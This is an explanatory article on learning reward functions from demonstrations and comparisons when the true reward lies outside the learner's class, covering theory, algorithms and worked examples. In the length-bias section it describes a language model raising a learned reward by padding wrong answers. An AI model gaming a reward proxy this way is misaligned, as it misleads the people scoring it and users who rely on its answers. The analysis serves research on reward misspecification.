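# Learning human rewards when the true reward is outside the model: what demonstrations and comparisons can and cannot teach

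## What does it mean for the true reward to lie outside the learner's class?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what people want from how they act and from their judgements, such as which of two outcomes they prefer. The learner, a computer program, uses this data to fit a *reward function*, which assigns a number to every decision in every situation, with higher numbers for better decisions. A system then acts to make that number large. Engineers use this method when they cannot write the reward by hand, for instance in robotics and in training large language models. Nearly all such methods search a fixed family of candidate rewards, and their guarantees apply only if that family contains the true reward, the one behind people's choices.

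A driving system gives a plain case. Bhatia, Bartlett and colleagues (2021), in *Agnostic learning with unknown utilities*, point out that misreading a stop sign is far more dangerous than misreading a roadside post box. Let the *situation* x be what stands at the roadside, and let the *decision* y be either to brake or to drive on. The true reward u\*(x, y) is a number between 0 and 1. With figures invented for illustration:

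| Situation x | u\*(x, brake) | u\*(x, drive on) | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Post box | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |

The *reward gap* is the amount of reward lost by making the wrong decision instead of the right one. A *demonstration* is a situation and the decision an expert made in it, such as "stop sign, brake". A *pairwise comparison* is a person's judgment of which of two decisions is better in the same situation, such as "at a post box, driving on beats braking". A learner can work out which decision is right from either kind of data. The reward gap, shown in the last column of the table, is much harder to infer, and most of the trouble with misspecified rewards comes from it.

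### Where reward inference came from

Economists had long inferred what buyers value from what they buy, an approach called revealed preferences. Ng and Russell (2000) brought a version of the problem into machine learning. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* defines the task as "extracting a reward function given observed, optimal behavior". In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) distinguish this task from preference elicitation, which usually concerns single choices, whereas inverse reinforcement learning handles long sequences of them.

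Apprenticeship learning changed the learner's goal from recovering the reward to doing about as well as the demonstrator, measured by a reward the learner never sees. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) traces this approach to Abbeel and Ng (2004) and Syed and Schapire (2007). Early algorithms took the reward to be a weighted sum of known features, which is already a strong assumption about the reward class.

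Comparisons became the main source of data with reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard pipeline for language models. Developers first train the model to imitate demonstrations, which are expert answers. They then fit a reward model, a second network that scores answers, to people's choices between pairs of answers. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well.

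### From a class of rewards to a class of models

The *reward class* R is the set of reward functions the learner considers. It may be narrow, such as all weighted sums of ten features, or enormous, such as every function one neural network can compute with different weights. Even the neural network's class is finite, because a network with N parameters of 32 bits each can express at most 2^(32N) reward functions (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*).

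The *model class* F is the set of decision rules the learner may output, where a decision rule f maps each situation to a decision. A reward class induces a model class. Take one reward r from R, go through the situations, and in each pick the decision that r scores highest:

f_r(x) = argmax_y r(x, y).

Repeating this for every r in R gives the induced class. Many different rewards can lead to the same rule. In the driving case, any reward that ranks braking highest at stop signs and driving on highest at post boxes yields the perfect rule, whatever the gaps between its values. One reward can also lead to many rules when options tie. A mathematics question may have millions of correct solutions, all with reward 1, and then every way of choosing among them, at random or not, is optimal. Joshi and colleagues observe that a finite reward class can therefore induce an infinite class of optimal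 policies (a policy is a decision rule that may randomize).

A reward class can therefore lack the true reward without harming decisions. It is enough that one reward in the class ranks the same decision first as the true reward does in every situation, and that the learner finds this reward and is free to use the rule it induces. Joshi and colleagues prove a useful instance for an expert who always decides optimally. They define an artificial reward that gives 1 to every answer the expert might produce and 0 to all others. Any policy whose average artificial reward is at least 1 − ε loses at most ε of the true reward, even though the two rewards may differ greatly.

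In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) study another such case, in which the true reward equals a member of the class plus a term that depends only on the situation. This term shifts the rewards of all decisions in a situation equally, so it doesn't change their order. But a learner may still fail to find a member that orders decisions correctly. Suppose the class contains two rewards, both exactly right about stop signs, and the true reward at post boxes is 1 for driving on and 0.9 for braking. There, the first member gives driving on 0.1 and braking 0, which is the right order, while the second gives them 0.9 and 1, which is the wrong order. A learner that fits people's numerical ratings by least squares will choose the second, because its squared errors at post boxes add up to 0.02, against 1.62 for the first. A learner that fits the *difference* between the two ratings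 will choose the first, whose error is then zero. Lee and colleagues prove that fitting differences removes the error due to a situation-only term. They also show that, for rewards linear in their features, the differences can be noisier to estimate, so neither method is always better.

### Judging a learner when the truth may be elsewhere

A problem is *realizable* when the truth is in the learner's class and *misspecified* when it is not. Both words need a complement, since there are two classes. The reward class is realizable if it contains u\*. The model class is realizable if it contains a rule that takes the best decision in every situation, apart from situations that never arise. *Agnostic learning* drops the assumption and asks only that the learner do nearly as well as the best member of its class. For a model class F and an output f̂, the shortfall is the *excess risk*:

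err(f̂) = max_{f ∈ F} E[u\*(x, f(x))] − E[u\*(x, f̂(x))],

where E is the average over the situations that the system will meet.

Suppose the car's computer can run only rules that respond to red objects regardless of shape, and that stop signs and post boxes are both red and equally common. The model class then has two rules, "brake for red" and "ignore red". Braking for red earns (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95 on average and ignoring red earns (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, so ignoring red has an excess risk of 0.45. Braking for red has an excess risk of zero, although it brakes for every post box and earns 0.05 less than a perfect driver would. Excess risk measures how much worse a rule does than the best rule in the class, so it leaves out any loss caused by the limits of the class itself.

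Both rules are wrong in exactly half of the situations, so ordinary classification, which assigns a loss of 1 to every mistake, would score them equally. An expert's demonstrations also fit both rules equally well, and the proof that no learner can find the best model from demonstrations alone builds on this tie. Treated as a reward, the classification loss ranks the right decision first in every situation and is wrong only about how much better that decision is than the alternatives. This error wouldn't matter if the model class contained the perfect rule, but with the two red-object rules it hides a loss of 0.45. Bhatia and colleagues prove the general result that not knowing u\* hurts the learner only when the model class is misspecified.

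Not all work described as "agnostic" uses this yardstick, and a guarantee under one yardstick need not hold under another. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, give each question a set of correct answers and use hypotheses that predict whole sets. They compare the learner's error with the smallest probability, over the hypotheses, that the predicted set differs from the correct one, and they count all mistakes equally. Joshi and colleagues, like Chakraborty and Ma, compare the learner with the demonstrator. This target is demanding when the demonstrator makes decisions that no rule in F can reproduce, and lenient when the demonstrator is poor.

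A learner is *proper* if it must output a member of its model class and *improper* if it may output any rule. In the driving case, a proper learner has to weigh missed stop signs against needless stops. An improper learner could avoid this trade-off by using shape as well as colour and copying the expert in each kind of situation. Bhatia and colleagues study proper learners, while Hanneke and colleagues study improper ones.

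### From rewards to answers

To infer a reward from behaviour, a learner must also assume how one leads to the other. That assumption is the *behaviour model*. For demonstrations, the simplest one is that the expert always takes the best decision. For comparisons, the usual choice is the *Bradley–Terry model*, under which the probability that a person prefers y to y′ in situation x is

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[u\*(x, y) − u\*(x, y′)])).

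When two decisions have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward difference of 1 raises the better decision's chance to 73%, and a difference of 0.1 raises it to only about 52.5%. The formula can be derived by assuming that the person perceives each reward with a random error and picks whichever looks larger. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, which is a bell-like curve, the result is exactly the logistic formula above. Zeng and colleagues place it in a long line of discrete-choice models, which researchers first used to describe how people tell stimuli apart and how they choose between means of urban transport. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so a term that depends on the situation alone cancels. A difference of 1 has meaning only relative to the size of the person's errors, because doubling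 both the rewards and the errors leaves the answers unchanged.

### Three errors under one name

Papers use "misspecified" for several failures that call for different remedies. One is a reward class that lacks the true reward. As the post-box ratings showed, this leads to wrong decisions unless some reward in the class still ranks the right decision first and the fitting method finds such a reward.

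The model class can also be misspecified, meaning that it lacks the best decision rule. This can happen even if the designer knows u\* exactly, because a car that responds only to colour will make mistakes under any reward. If the reward class induces the model class, a reward class that contains u\* also induces the best rule, so a misspecified model class implies a misspecified reward class. If designers choose the two classes separately, either error can occur alone. Language-model training usually keeps the reward model and the language model separate, but Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) combines them by training the language model directly on comparisons. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that each language model corresponds under DPO to an implicit reward, so limits on the language model become limits on the reward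 class.

The remaining error is a wrong behaviour model. Even if the reward class contains u\* and the model class contains the perfect rule, the learner can go wrong because people do not act or answer as it assumes. Skalse and Abate consider some error of this kind unavoidable outside very narrow domains, since the standard models all essentially assume that people are noisily optimal. The damage depends on how the expert differs from the model. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if the expert is only more or less random than assumed, the learner recovers a rescaled copy of the reward that ranks decisions in the same order. If the expert is slightly mistaken about the goal, the learned reward contains the same mistake, and further demonstrations reduce only the sampling error.

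A richer reward class does not fix every error in the behaviour model. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A must sum to zero, because each is a difference of rewards. If people's choices break that rule, no reward function can reproduce them. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measures this error separately from the error caused by too small a class of scores.

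### Why a class misses the truth

Sometimes the true reward lies outside the class because the learner lacks a feature. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) constructs a case in which the true reward contains products of two different state variables, while the learner's class allows only the square of each variable. A driving reward could easily have this form, since speed and nearness to a crossing may each be harmless alone but deadly together. A learner that adds up a separate penalty for each cannot express that. Including unneeded features is a milder fault, because the true reward stays in the class, with a weight of zero on the extras. If there are few enough situations to list, the learner can avoid the problem by storing a separate number for every situation and decision.

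In large models, the true reward usually lies outside the learner's class because the model has limited capacity. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are pairs of prompts and answers, so the rewards it can express form a lower-dimensional surface in the space of all rewards. Gopalan and colleagues give a small example with three answers and one adjustable parameter. Near the starting model, the learner can express only rewards of the form (α, −α, 0), but the true reward is (1, 2, 0). No value of α ranks both of the first two answers above the third, as the true reward does. A negative α still correctly ranks the second answer first, but a positive α wrongly ranks the first answer first.

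Finally, the reward may depend on context that the class leaves out. Braking for a post box is a nuisance on an empty road but may cause a crash when a lorry is close behind. Suppose the reward for braking at a post box is 0.9 on an empty road and 0 with a lorry behind, and that post boxes outnumber stop signs three to one. On empty roads, "brake for red" earns 0.925 on average and "ignore red" earns 0.75, so braking is the better rule. If there is always a lorry behind, braking earns 0.25 and ignoring red still earns 0.75, so ignoring red is better. The best rule available to the car has changed, but the right decision at each object has not, so an expert's demonstrations would be identical on both roads. A reward class with no input for the traffic behind must give braking at a post box the same reward in both cases.

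## How much can demonstrations teach when the true reward is in the class?

When the true reward is in a finite class of candidates, demonstrations can teach a learner to decide almost as well as the expert who gave them. The number of demonstrations needed grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates. Joshi and colleagues prove this for problems in which a question may have many correct answers and the learner sees only one. The usual training method, likelihood maximization, can fail on the same problems, and for some infinite classes every method fails.

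### One correct answer per question

In the simplest version, a reward gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. A reward *accepts* an answer if it gives that answer 1. The learner starts with a list R of candidate rewards that includes the true one. For each training question, it sees one answer from the expert, but not the answer's reward or whether a different answer would also have been correct. It must then answer new questions from the same source with an average reward at most ε below the expert's.

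Joshi and colleagues assume nothing about how the expert chooses among correct answers, whereas the standard analysis of imitation assumes that the expert's policy belongs to a small known class Π. For mathematics, the standard assumption means modelling which proof a particular student would write, down to the wording, even though the learner only needs to know what makes a proof correct.

If the expert is always right, assuming a small reward class is weaker than assuming a small policy class. Any policy class can be turned into a reward class of at most the same size by replacing each policy with the artificial reward described earlier, which accepts exactly the answers that policy might produce. The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose the reward class contains only one reward, which accepts every answer to every question. Any answer the learner gives is then correct, even if it has no data.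 But if there are infinitely many questions, no number of demonstrations will teach it which answers the expert prefers on the questions it hasn't seen.

### Why maximizing likelihood can fail

Developers train language models on demonstrations by likelihood maximization, which picks the policy that makes the expert's observed answers most probable. This works well when the expert is optimal and belongs to a small policy class Π. The loss after m demonstrations is then at most of order log|Π|/m, because the learned policy comes to imitate the expert's whole distribution of answers.

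Joshi and colleagues show how maximum likelihood can fail with a small reward class. Their example has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and two rewards. The reward r₀ accepts only 0, and r₀₁ accepts both. If r₀ is the true reward, the expert always answers 0, which is also correct under r₀₁, so no demonstration rules out r₀₁. Maximum likelihood then selects a policy from all those that are optimal for at least one of the two rewards. The selected policy must answer 0 on the training questions, but the likelihood doesn't depend on its answers to new questions, so it could answer 1 to all of them. If nearly all test questions are new, its accuracy can be close to zero.

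That failure depends on how the learner breaks a tie, since a policy that always answers 0 has the same likelihood. Joshi and colleagues also prove a second failure that involves no ties. Here the learner considers one policy per reward, which picks uniformly at random among the answers the reward accepts. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose there is one question, the true reward accepts 11 answers, a false reward accepts 10, and the two lists share a single answer. The expert always gives the shared answer. Each demonstration has probability 1/11 under the true reward's policy and 1/10 under the false one's, so the learner chooses the false reward, and more demonstrations only strengthen the evidence for it. The learner then picks from the false reward's list and is right one time in ten. If the lists are longer but still share only one answer, its accuracy falls towards zero.

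In this example, the reward class contains the true reward and the expert never makes mistakes. However, the behaviour model wrongly assumes that the expert chooses uniformly among correct answers, which a real expert need not do.

### A vote among candidate rewards

Each example has a safe choice, since both r₀ and r₀₁ accept answer 0, and the shared answer is on both lists. This suggests taking a majority vote among the candidates that have accepted every demonstration so far, and giving the answer that the largest number of them accept. This method eventually learns, but it can make up to |R| − 1 mistakes, because each mistake may eliminate only one candidate. For a neural network with N 32-bit parameters, that number is enormous.

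Joshi and colleagues fix this by weighting the votes. Every reward starts with weight 1, and each round has three steps:

1. The learner receives a question and gives the answer whose accepting rewards have the largest total weight.
2. The expert gives a correct answer.
3. The learner updates each reward's weight. The weight drops to zero if the reward doesn't accept the expert's answer. It stays the same if the reward accepts both answers. It doubles if the reward accepts the expert's answer but not the learner's.

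The doubling is new. It happens whether or not the learner's answer was wrong, because the learner can't tell. The learner only has to evaluate each candidate on two answers it already has.

This small run has four candidate rewards, A, B, C and D, and D is the true one. Each question has two possible answers, p and q, and the expert answers q every time. The second column leaves out rewards whose weight has already dropped to zero.

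| Round | Rewards accepting each answer | Votes | Learner's answer | Weights of A, B, C, D afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p: A, B, C; q: B, C, D | 3 to 3 | p (wrong) | 0, 1, 1, 2 |
| 2 | p: B, C; q: C, D | 2 to 3 | q | 0, 0, 1, 2 |
| 3 | p: C; q: D | 1 to 2 | q | 0, 0, 0, 2 |

In round 1 the learner breaks a tie the wrong way. The expert's answer eliminates A, and D's weight doubles because D accepts q but not p. That extra weight decides the next two rounds. With unweighted votes, round 2 would be a 2–2 tie and round 3 a 1–1 tie. A learner that broke ties towards p would then make three mistakes, the most possible with four candidates.

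### Why the mistakes are few

The proof that the weighted vote makes at most log₂|R| mistakes follows two quantities, the total weight and the weight of the true reward.

The total weight never grows. In any round, the weight added comes from rewards that accept the expert's answer but not the learner's, while the weight removed includes all the weight on rewards that accept the learner's answer but not the expert's. The learner chose the answer with the most weight behind it, so the rewards that accept its answer have at least as much total weight as those that accept the expert's. This remains true when the rewards that accept both are excluded. Each round therefore removes at least as much weight as it adds, and the total never exceeds its starting value of |R|.

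Meanwhile, the true reward never drops to zero, because the expert's answers are always correct. Each time the learner makes a mistake, the true reward accepts the expert's answer but not the learner's, so its weight doubles. After M mistakes its weight is at least 2^M. Since one reward can't weigh more than all of them together,

2^M ≤ |R|, and so M ≤ log₂|R|.

The learner makes at most two mistakes with four candidates and at most nine with a thousand, no matter how many questions follow or how the expert chooses among correct answers. For the neural network above, the limit is 32N, which is proportional to the number of parameters. If the learner may give k answers and only one needs to be correct, a variant of the rule lowers the limit to the logarithm of |R| in base k + 1. With nine answers per question and a thousand candidates, the limit is three mistakes.

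### From mistakes to the number of demonstrations

Most learners train first and answer later. To get such a learner, Joshi and colleagues run the vote once through m demonstrations and store the weights at every step. For each new question, the learner picks one of the m steps at random and answers as it would have at that point. Its expected error is then at most the number of mistakes divided by m. With a thousand candidate rewards and a thousand demonstrations, that is at most 0.9%. To keep the error below ε with probability 1 − δ, the learner needs a number of demonstrations of order

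(log|R| + log(1/δ)) / ε.

The number of possible answers doesn't appear in this formula, and neither does the number of correct ones.

With a gentler update, the method also works for rewards between 0 and 1 and for experts who sometimes err. For each candidate r, the update multiplies the weight by (1 + γ) raised to the power of the reward that the learner's answer loses under r, and by (1 − γ) raised to the power of the reward that the expert's answer loses under r, where γ, between 0 and 1, sets the step size. In general, the learner needs on the order of log|R|/ε² demonstrations to match an imperfect expert, and this falls towards log|R|/ε as the expert approaches perfection. At ε = 1%, these expressions equal 10,000 log|R| and 100 log|R|.

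Syed and Schapire had the main idea in 2007. Their algorithm for apprenticeship learning also keeps weights over possible components of the reward, finds the best policy for the weighted sum, and adjusts the weights by multiplication. It handles sequences of decisions, which the newer method covers only when each action has a predictable effect. Joshi and colleagues, who learned of that work while writing their paper, believe that its guarantee adapts to single decisions with on the order of log|R|/ε² demonstrations. Their paper adds the faster rate for good experts and a simpler algorithm that goes through the data once.

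The learner doesn't need to find the true reward for any of this. In the example with r₀ and r₀₁, it never rules out either candidate, but it is still right because it gives an answer that is correct under both. It also doesn't need to know the reward gaps, as long as it is free to make the right decision in every situation, unlike the car that responded only to colour.

The guarantee bounds the number of demonstrations the algorithm needs, but not its computing time. As written, the algorithm stores a separate weight for every candidate, which for a neural network means up to 2^(32N) weights. Joshi and colleagues expect that practical approximations exist but do not provide one. The result therefore shows what could be learned from the data, but the guarantee does not carry over to the fine-tuning methods in use today.

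### Infinite classes that remain learnable

Many reward classes have continuous parameters and so infinitely many members, which makes log|R| useless as a bound. *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) shows that the weighted vote can still work. The method replaces the class with a finite set of representatives and turns each one into a yes-or-no test of whether an answer is within a tolerance τ of the best answer under that reward. It does this for tolerances of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, with more representatives at finer tolerances. All the tests vote together, and their weights follow the same rule of dropping to zero, staying the same or doubling.

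At each tolerance τ, one representative lies within τ of the true reward. Its test always passes the expert's answer, so it never drops out, and its weight doubles whenever the learner loses more than 2τ. Large losses are therefore rare, and small losses, which may be more frequent, add little to the total. For a typical class with d parameters, the total loss over any number of rounds is at most proportional to d. Dewasurendra also shows that no learner can do better in general. If there are d questions with two answers each, and a separate coin flip decides which answer to each is right, any learner is wrong half the time when a question first comes up, for an expected loss of d/2.

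The combined vote may not match the choices of any single reward in the class, so the learner is improper. The learner can also be very slow, although it runs in polynomial time for classes with one continuous parameter.

### A class that demonstrations cannot teach

A finite number of parameters limits how much a class can vary. Without some limit on this variation, demonstrations may fail even though the true reward is in the class and the expert is always right. Hanneke and colleagues give an example with infinitely many questions and three possible answers, 1, 2 and 3. All but one of the rewards in the class accept 1 on every question, together with either 2 or 3, depending on the question. The class contains one such reward for every possible sequence of 2s and 3s. The remaining reward, g, accepts both 2 and 3 on every question, but never 1.

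Being told whether one answer is correct is enough to learn this class. The learner proposes answer 1 to any question. If it is told that this is correct, it can answer 1 from then on and never be wrong. If not, the true reward is g, and the learner can always answer 2.

Demonstrations may never settle the matter. Suppose the expert never happens to answer 1, and instead gives 2 on some questions and 3 on others. This fits g, which accepts both. It also fits a reward that accepts 1 together with whatever the expert says. To see how badly any learner must do, choose the expert's answer to each question by a fair coin flip, and let g be the true reward with probability 1/3. On a question the learner has not seen:

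- Answer 1 is wrong if g is true, which has probability 1/3.
- Answer 2 is wrong if g is false and the coin chose 3, which has probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.
- Answer 3 is wrong with probability 1/3 for the same reason.

Any answer to a new question has a 1/3 chance of being wrong. If there are far more questions than demonstrations, nearly every test question is new, so any learner's expected error is close to 1/3. There must then be some reward in the class for which the learner's error is at least as large as this expected error.

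This is consistent with the guarantee for finite classes. With n questions, the class has 2^n + 1 different rewards. The logarithm of that number is about n, so the guarantee requires more demonstrations than there are questions. By then a learner could have seen most of the questions and could copy the expert's answers. Learning is hard here because a demonstration on one question doesn't help with the others.

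### When demonstrations are enough

Hanneke and colleagues determine exactly when this obstacle arises for classes in which every question has at most ℓ correct answers. The *intersection* of several rewards accepts an answer only if all of them do, and it leaves out questions on which they have no accepted answer in common. A class with this limit is learnable from demonstrations exactly when the intersections of up to ℓ + 1 of its members are learnable from complete answer sets, which list every correct answer to each training question.

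The condition is necessary because, if the expert's answers always lie in the intersection of several rewards, the data fit all of them. A successful learner has to do well whichever is true, so most of its answers must lie in the intersection too. In the three-answer class, the intersection of g with any other reward accepts one answer per question, either 2 or 3, in an arbitrary pattern, so even complete answer sets for some questions give no information about the others. With r₀ and r₀₁, the intersection is just r₀, so it adds no difficulty.

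The number ℓ + 1 comes from a fact about sets. If a group of rewards has no accepted answer in common on a question, then some subgroup of at most ℓ + 1 rewards has none either. Any reward in the group accepts at most ℓ answers, and for each of those answers, some other reward in the group does not accept it. The first reward and one such reward for each of its answers form the subgroup.

The condition is also sufficient. The learner keeps a set of candidates that fit the demonstrations and in which any ℓ + 1 members rarely conflict, where a conflict means that no answer is acceptable to all of them. It then needs answers that most of these candidates accept. Suppose that on some question even the best answer is wrong for a share ν of the candidates, and that we draw ℓ + 1 of them at random. The first accepts at most ℓ answers. Each of the other ℓ can rule out a different one of these, with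 probability at least ν, so the group conflicts with probability at least ν^ℓ. With ℓ = 2, an error of 10% could produce conflicts in only 1% of draws. To bring the error down to ε, the learner must make conflicts as rare as ε^ℓ, which takes on the order of ε^(−ℓ) demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors.

### How costly demonstrations can be

For some classes, no learner can avoid this limitation. In one example with ℓ = 2, the questions are the cells of an n × n grid, and each has two possible answers, 1 and 2. A coin flip for each cell decides which answer the expert gives. The other answer is nearly always correct too. But in one secret column, 1 is correct only if the expert gives it, and in one secret row, 2 is correct only if the expert gives it. The demonstrations depend only on the coin flips, so they carry no information about the secret row or column.

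On a new cell, the learner's answer differs from the expert's half of the time, and when it does, it is wrong with probability 1/n. The error on new cells is therefore 1/(2n), and reducing the overall error much below that requires seeing a large share of all n² cells. Reaching an error of ε thus takes on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations. With complete answer sets, the learner needs only on the order of 1/ε examples. About one in 2n of them would show a cell where only 2 is correct, which reveals the secret column, and the learner would find the secret row in the same way. It would then know a correct answer for every cell except the one where the row and column cross.

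On a grid with ℓ dimensions, the number of demonstrations needed rises to order ε^(−ℓ). At an error of 1%, and ignoring constants, that is 10,000 demonstrations for ℓ = 2 and a million for ℓ = 3, whereas about a hundred complete answer sets are enough in both cases. These figures are for the worst classes. Hanneke and colleagues also describe classes that are just as complex by their measure but need only on the order of 1/ε demonstrations.

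Hanneke and colleagues disclose that they developed most of their results, including this theorem about demonstrations, with help from Claude and ChatGPT. The three-answer example is short enough to check by hand. The theorem also depends on the limit ℓ on the number of correct answers. Hanneke and colleagues prove that without such a limit, no complexity measure that depends only on the finite parts of a class can separate the learnable classes from the rest. A mathematics question with millions of acceptable solutions is close to that situation. An ℓ in the millions makes ε^(−ℓ) too large to be a useful sample size, while the bound of log|R|/ε for a finite reward class does not change.

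## What does a learner infer when no reward in its class is right?

The weighted vote needs the true reward among its candidates, because otherwise every weight can drop to zero. Most reward learning uses likelihood instead, and a likelihood method always returns a reward. With enough data, it settles on the reward in the class that best predicts people's choices, even if that reward predicts them poorly.

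### The closest wrong reward

Suppose people prefer the first of two answers with probability p, while a candidate reward, put through the Bradley–Terry formula, predicts q. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how far the prediction is from the truth:

KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Over many comparisons, a candidate's average log-likelihood approaches the average of p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). This equals the average of p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) minus the average divergence. The first term is the same for every candidate, so in the limit the most likely candidate is the one with the smallest average divergence. That divergence is zero if the class contains the true reward. Otherwise, the learner ends up with the wrong reward whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the true ones, which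 need not be the one that leads to the best decisions.

A Bayesian learner, which keeps a probability for every candidate, also converges on the closest one. Each comparison multiplies the odds between two candidates by the ratio of the probabilities the candidates gave to the choice people made. After n comparisons, the log-odds in favour of the closer candidate are about n times the difference between the two divergences. The odds therefore grow exponentially even if neither candidate is right, so high confidence in one reward means only that the others in the class fit worse.

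### A reward that depends only on length

Suppose each comparison pairs a correct answer, with true reward 2, and a wrong one, with true reward 0. If people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, they prefer the correct answer 88% of the time. The learner's class contains only rewards of the form w × length, where w is an adjustable number. The two answers always differ in length by one unit, and the correct one is longer in 80% of pairs.

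The longer answer wins if it is correct and people choose well, or if it is wrong and people slip. The total probability is 0.8 × 0.8808 + 0.2 × 0.1192 = 0.7285. The best-fitting w makes the formula return exactly this probability for one unit of length, which gives w = ln(0.7285/0.2715), or about 0.99. Other mixtures of pairs give other weights:

| Pairs in which the correct answer is longer | How often the longer answer wins | Fitted w |
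|---|---|---|
| 80% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 27% | −0.99 |

People apply the same true reward in all three rows, and length is worth nothing to them in any of them.

In the first row, the average divergence is 0.33 at w = 0, 0.22 at w = 0.99 and 0.30 at w = 2. The best fit is a compromise because a weight of 2 would predict people's choices perfectly whenever the correct answer is longer, but very badly for the other pairs. After 100 comparisons, the odds for 0.99 over 0 are typically about 50,000 to one. After 100,000 comparisons, a Bayesian learner with a broad starting belief puts nearly all its probability within 0.02 of 0.99.

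This wrong reward is still useful on pairs like those in the training data. A system that picks the higher-scoring answer always picks the longer one, so it is right 80% of the time and earns 1.6 on average, compared with 1 for choosing at random. But if the system is later given pairs in which the correct answer is longer only 20% of the time, it earns 0.4 on average, worse than chance. The fitted scores would not reveal the change, because the longer answer still scores 0.99 more than the shorter one.

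Optimization can break the correlation even if the questions stay the same. A language model trained to raise this score can do so by writing more. If it pads a wrong answer until it is five units longer than a correct one, the fitted reward predicts that 99% of people will prefer the padded answer, but only 12% will. Length bias also occurs in the reward models that developers use in practice.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the learned reward as a·q + (1 − a)·s, where q is the true probability that an answer is acceptable, s is a spurious feature that people happened to favor in their choices, and a, between 0 and 1, measures alignment. In a made-up example with a = 0.5, an answer with q = 0.8 and s = 0.2 scores 0.5, while one with q = 0.5 and s = 0.9 scores 0.7, so training pushes a language model towards the less acceptable answer. The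 paper constructs a two-point case where optimizing such a reward lowers the true acceptance rate, even though the reward looked predictive during training.

### The best fit may not decide best

In the first row of the length table, the fitted weight has the right sign, so no other reward in the class would decide better on similar pairs. A small change to the data makes the weight negative. If the correct answer is still one unit longer in 80% of pairs but ten units shorter in the other 20%, the fitted weight is about −0.09. A positive weight would make very confident wrong predictions about the pairs with a large length difference, and likelihood penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The learner therefore prefers the shorter answer and is right in only 20% of pairs, although any positive weight would be right in 80%. Its excess risk is 1.2 out of a possible 2, and more data of the same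 kind won't reduce it.

The fit also depends on which pairs people compare. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO finds the reward in its class whose predictions diverge least from people's choices, weighting each pair by how often people compared it. In their example, three answers have true rewards (1, 2, 0), and the class contains only rewards of the form (α, −α, 0). The best fit is α = 1 if people compare only the first and third answers, and α = −2 if they compare only the second and third.

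If the data include all three pairs but compare the first and third answers four times as often as either other pair, α is positive and the wrong answer ranks first. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO can reverse people's preferences in this way, and can even lower a language model's average reward below what it was before training.

### A wrong model of the person

A wrong behaviour model can also distort the best fit, even when the class contains the true reward. In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Steinhardt and Evans describe how this happens when a learner misjudges what a person can do, what they know or what they plan.

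In one simulation, a learner watches Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. Working lowers her total reward by 1, and finishing adds R, less a small penalty for each day of delay. She waits until the last possible day. A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never, because waiting gains nothing. After six days of waiting, a learner that assumes Alice is rational apart from random noise therefore assigns a very high probability to R being less than 1, which it interprets as Alice not caring about the task.

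When Alice finally does the work, this learner's estimate of R jumps back to roughly where it began, because the only explanation left is that she acts almost at random. Steinhardt and Evans also tried a learner that allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which people give immediate costs extra weight relative to later ones. This learner never became confident that Alice didn't care. If the data had stopped on day six, the first learner would have reached a firm and possibly false conclusion, with no sign that anything was wrong.

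Missing information has a similar effect. If someone walks to a café without knowing it has already closed, a learner that assumes people know everything relevant may infer that this person wanted a walk rather than a drink.

The learner can also be wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) tests this in simulations where a person must choose between poor routes that cross lava, and picks the one with slightly less lava. If the robot assumes that every alternative was better than the chosen route, it infers that the person prefers bad routes, and its belief moves directly away from the true reward. The regret, or the reward lost by acting on the mistaken belief, could be ten times the worst regret from milder errors about the options.

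Long-term plans are hard to infer because a large error about values may barely reduce predictive accuracy. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could reach 100%, but small errors about the plan might bring it below 99%, and the learner would then choose the wrong explanation. That explanation also fails in new circumstances, because it predicts that the person will continue the boring task even when a shortcut to the goal appears.

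Steinhardt and Evans accept as reasonable the objection that real behaviour is richer than this, and that how someone studies, for example, usually shows why. But they point out that a model with the right mechanism doesn't always predict better. In language modelling, simple models of word sequences had outperformed models built on grammatical trees, even though sentences have a tree structure according to linguistic theory. This example doesn't show how often the same problem arises when the data concern human goals.

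Better prediction might not reveal a person's true values. Steinhardt and Evans's last example is Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed. His behaviour across many hypothetical situations fits both the theory that he values smoking and the theory that he is addicted and doesn't value it. An assistant should treat him differently depending on which theory is true. They conclude that standard inverse reinforcement learning would not find his true values even with unlimited data from such situations.

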